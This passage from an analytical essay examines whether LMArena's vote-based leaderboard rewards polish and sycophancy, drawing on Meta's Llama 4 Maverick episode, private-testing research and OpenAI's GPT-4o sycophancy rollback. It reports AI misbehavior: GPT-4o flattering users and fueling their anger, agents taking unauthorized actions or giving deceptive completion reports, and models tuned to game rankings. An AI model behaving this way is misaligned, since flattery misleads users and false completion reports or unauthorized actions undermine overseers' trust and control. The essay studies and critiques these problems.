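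LMArena also filters votes, and its changelog describes several filters from July and September 2025. One limits how often the same popular prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another drops conversations in which users try to identify the model, which removes less than 4%. A third, similar to the test that LMArena's founders described in 2024, discards votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

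If the third filter removed every voter in the opening example who chose at random, X would again win 70% of battles, but most of the voters who favored decoration would still be counted.

In November 2025, a month before Surge's post, LMArena launched a leaderboard for expert-level questions. It uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. People who write such prompts probably know more about the subject than the average visitor, but LMArena screens only the prompts and does not test voters' knowledge.

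### From votes to agents' work

The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that comparing two answers is different from using a model to get something done. Someone who asks a question just to see which reply is better may be misled by polish, while someone trying to fix broken code will notice if it stays broken.

LMArena moved in this direction in June 2026 when it launched Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line). The ranking draws on what happens in real sessions, including whether users download the files an agent makes, ask it to try again or express disapproval. An updated version in November covered more than 10.9 million user sessions, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a collection of software announcements.

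Formatting is unlikely to help an agent whose program crashes, but measures of agents' behavior can also mislead. LMArena first measured how well agents respond to correction only by whether they fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. A measure of how quickly agents recovered from command-line errors had a similar flaw. LMArena corrected both in the autumn of 2026 and explained the changes publicly. The error-recovery measure now uses a language model to classify which errors were the agent's fault, so it still involves judgment.

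On 8 October 2026, LMArena added an Alignment Index, also built from real agent sessions. It tracks failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". These are closer to what Chen and Surge want a leaderboard to penalize, since a person skimming a confident summary could easily miss them. But the index covers only agents, and LMArena still ranks ordinary chatbot answers by votes.

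## Does chasing leaderboard rank produce worse models?

Chen's fourth and fifth premises hold only if laboratories want rank, can gain it without building a better model, and release worse models because they pursue it. There is good evidence for the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to show.

### Do laboratories want rank?

Besides the second-hand accounts of corporate buyers and researchers' promotions, Chen has described an unnamed laboratory whose models regressed for six to twelve months. That would be direct evidence of harm if we knew which laboratory it was, how it measured the decline and why it blamed the leaderboard. Outsiders can't check this account or the others. When Surge AI launched Antidote, it also said, without naming any laboratories, that leaders of smaller ones demand a higher LMArena score within a month and that their researchers respond by tuning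 formatting, length and flattery.

Better evidence of motive comes from OpenAI. In early December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" memo about competition from Google, whose Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on LMArena the month before. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on the memo by Sam Schechner and colleagues. Altman's first priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and he gave as an example that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". People familiar with the matter also told the Journal that OpenAI paid close attention to the leaderboard. So the chief executive of at least one leading laboratory explicitly sought a high rank, though he was worried about Google's gains with consumers rather than the corporate sales meetings Chen described.

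Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer, began to suspect the same thing after using the models. According to The Decoder, a Gemini model once led LMArena by a wide margin but disappointed Karpathy in practice, while Claude 3.5, one of the best models he had tried, ranked much lower. Some small models with little knowledge of the world also ranked near the top. Karpathy concluded that laboratories had given LMArena different amounts of attention and, in words quoted by Surge AI, were "not getting better models overall but better LM Arena models". These are one user's impressions, but they are partly consistent with LMArena's 2024 style adjustment, which moved two small models down and Claude up.

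Gwern, whom Surge also quotes, blamed the voters more than the laboratories, calling many ratings fraudulent or the work of "people whose ratings you should be optimizing against". Taken literally, that is bad advice for mathematics at least, where LMArena's voters usually preferred a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download but entered a different model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, on LMArena. Meta had customized the experimental model to appeal to voters. It placed second, according to Surge AI. When someone asked it "what time is it?", it replied with bold text, emojis and several bulleted options, but never gave a straight answer.

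After users complained, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so people could judge for themselves, and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena promised to update its rules. Meta later acknowledged using a version optimized for the leaderboard, The Decoder reported, and the ordinary Maverick did significantly worse.

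The two versions came from the same model family, so tuning probably explains most of the gap between them. This is strong evidence that, at least in April 2025, a lab could gain rank without making a more capable model. LMArena made style control its default a month later, so the same tuning would presumably improve a model's rank less now.

Surge AI calls Maverick the "inevitable result" of optimizing for votes. But the episode is weak evidence that optimizing for votes makes released models worse, because Meta did not release the version it had tuned for voters. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which voters liked less. The ranking had misled them into expecting the second-best model in the world.

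### How much does private testing help?

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of two million battles in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. Google had tested ten and Amazon seven. LMArena let companies publish only the score of the model they released, so a company could test several models, pick the best performer and leave the other scores undisclosed.

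Part of the advantage is luck. If a laboratory enters 50 identical copies of one model, each copy gets different voters and prompts, so the scores will vary by chance and the highest will be too high. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a typical chance error of about six points. The luckiest of 50 copies would on average score about 14 points above its true level. In its reply to the paper, Arena gave a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the advantage shrinks to nothing as new votes come in, because the luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over to later ones.

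Singh and colleagues published a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by around 100 points. LMArena objected that the simulated scores came from a bell curve of arbitrary width. This is a good objection, because luck alone would give the best of ten identical models an extra 100 points only if each had received as few as about 30 votes.

If a laboratory tests 27 models, they probably differ from one another. If they differ in how they write, voters will have real preferences among them, and new votes will confirm those preferences. LMArena accepts this and considers it a benefit. It replied that any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This reply addresses the complaint that high scores come from luck, but it assumes that the variant voters like most is the best one,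 which Chen and Surge dispute.

LMArena's proposed remedy has the same limit. The company said that if a model's maker had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison also asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores. Readers could then see whether a company had a strong family of models or one version that happened to suit the voters. Karpathy suggested also looking at the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between companies' models. Its customers pay for the models they choose and have real work to do. Willison liked the idea but pointed out that one very large customer could shift the whole ranking.

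Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on LMArena's data could help a laboratory raise its rank. They trained versions of a model on mixtures containing 0% to 70% LMArena data and compared them on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the kinds of prompts LMArena's visitors write. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live votes.

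The same training made the model slightly worse on outside benchmarks, according to The Decoder. This is the closest anyone in the dispute has come to a controlled test of Chen's fifth premise. The result is in the direction he claims, but the loss was small and the gain on LMArena-style prompts was large. Some of that gain may also have been useful, since training on visitors' questions can teach a model to give better answers as well as more attractive ones.

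Large companies can do this most easily. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena's battles, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) had together received less than a third. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than they expected. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, at least twice as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

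### What made ChatGPT flatter its users?

Surge AI makes its most serious accusation against LMArena in the Antidote launch post. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it says OpenAI's pursuit of LMArena dominance was a major driver of ChatGPT's sycophancy crisis in 2025. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

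OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI trusted the trial and released the update. OpenAI did not mention LMArena in either post.

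The Journal traced the problem back to GPT-4o's training, which relied heavily on comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. OpenAI staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LMArena, it did far better than expected. The model's success with users led engineers to keep relying on user preferences in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

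This history supports Chen's claim that a laboratory can climb the leaderboard without making its model more capable, although little improvement on reasoning tests is not the same as a decline. It does not support Surge's account of the cause, because the feedback that the Journal and OpenAI blame came from ChatGPT's own users. LMArena's documented role was as a test that seemed to confirm OpenAI was on the right track. We can only infer how much that result influenced the engineers. They also saw a rise in ChatGPT's daily users that one person called a "'wow' bump", and would probably have continued for that reason alone.

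Surge's strongest quotation is also out of chronological order. Surge quotes what Altman wrote in a memo about being at the top of LMArena, says engineers "leaned into the slop that fed this goal", and then describes users losing touch with reality "by spring". But Altman wrote the memo in December 2025, more than seven months after OpenAI withdrew the update, so it cannot have caused the crisis. Surge also presents the leaderboard as the company's top priority, when Altman gave it as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve.

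The memo is still awkward for OpenAI because Altman was asking for more of the kind of training signal that had contributed to the problem, believing the company had dealt with its worst effects. By then, families of users who had become delusional or died by suicide had begun suing OpenAI. Surge states as fact that the model led to deaths, but OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

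ChatGPT's sycophancy does support Chen's broader complaint about quick votes, which also applies outside leaderboards. OpenAI trusted users' quick reactions over its experts' unease and released a worse model. But the experts were not a reliable safeguard either, since none had explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone.

People also liked the agreeable model for reasons other than haste. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusive and sparing with emojis. Many users complained that it was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. These users had used the old model for months, so reading more carefully before voting would not have changed their minds.

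### Do LMArena's votes reward agreement?

Even if LMArena's votes did not cause ChatGPT's sycophancy, a model trained on them could become sycophantic. A laboratory can use people's votes between pairs of answers to train a reward model that predicts their preferences. If agreeable answers win more often, the reward model will tend to score them higher, and a chatbot trained to earn high scores will learn to agree.

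*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, checked whether preferred answers are more agreeable. It used three sets of preference data, including 12,759 comparisons from LMArena. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The grader also judged whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy.

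| Source of preferences | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Paid crowdworkers (Anthropic's HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

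On LMArena, the two answers were usually equally agreeable, but when they differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. Much of this preference is harmless, since it appeared when factual claims were correct. In those cases, the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable exceeded the share that were less agreeable by 14.2 percentage points.

Worryingly, LMArena's voters favored agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims, such as a user's bad excuse for mistreating a friend, than on any other kind of claim the researchers reported separately. The researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, so if this one was barely above that size, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. But the annotators in five countries leaned slightly against agreement, so a preference for being told you are right is not inevitable.

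Payment does not seem to explain the difference. The crowdworkers, who were paid, had a larger overall gap than LMArena's volunteers, though a much smaller gap on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter. LMArena visitors pick a personal favorite, while Community Alignment's annotators may have thought more about values.

They also explain how harmless votes could do harm. If most users in the data are right and voters reward answers that agree with them, a reward model may learn the simpler rule that agreement wins, and apply it to users who are wrong. The researchers did not test this by training a model on the votes. Instead, they ran a training experiment in which AI judges scored a small Llama model's answers for qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when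 the judges' instructions played those qualities down.

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training, so a laboratory that ignored every leaderboard could still release a sycophantic one. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases.

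On Lenny's Podcast, Chen said that the models with the best scores are "often the worst" or have fundamental failures, which is a stronger claim than any of this evidence supports. On the French site Compar:IA, models that ranked higher with voters also tended to do better on capability tests. But a comparison between models cannot show how chasing votes affected any one of them, because a laboratory can make a model more capable and more flattering in the same release. To find out, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one on LMArena's votes and one on experts' judgments, and test both for accuracy and sycophancy.
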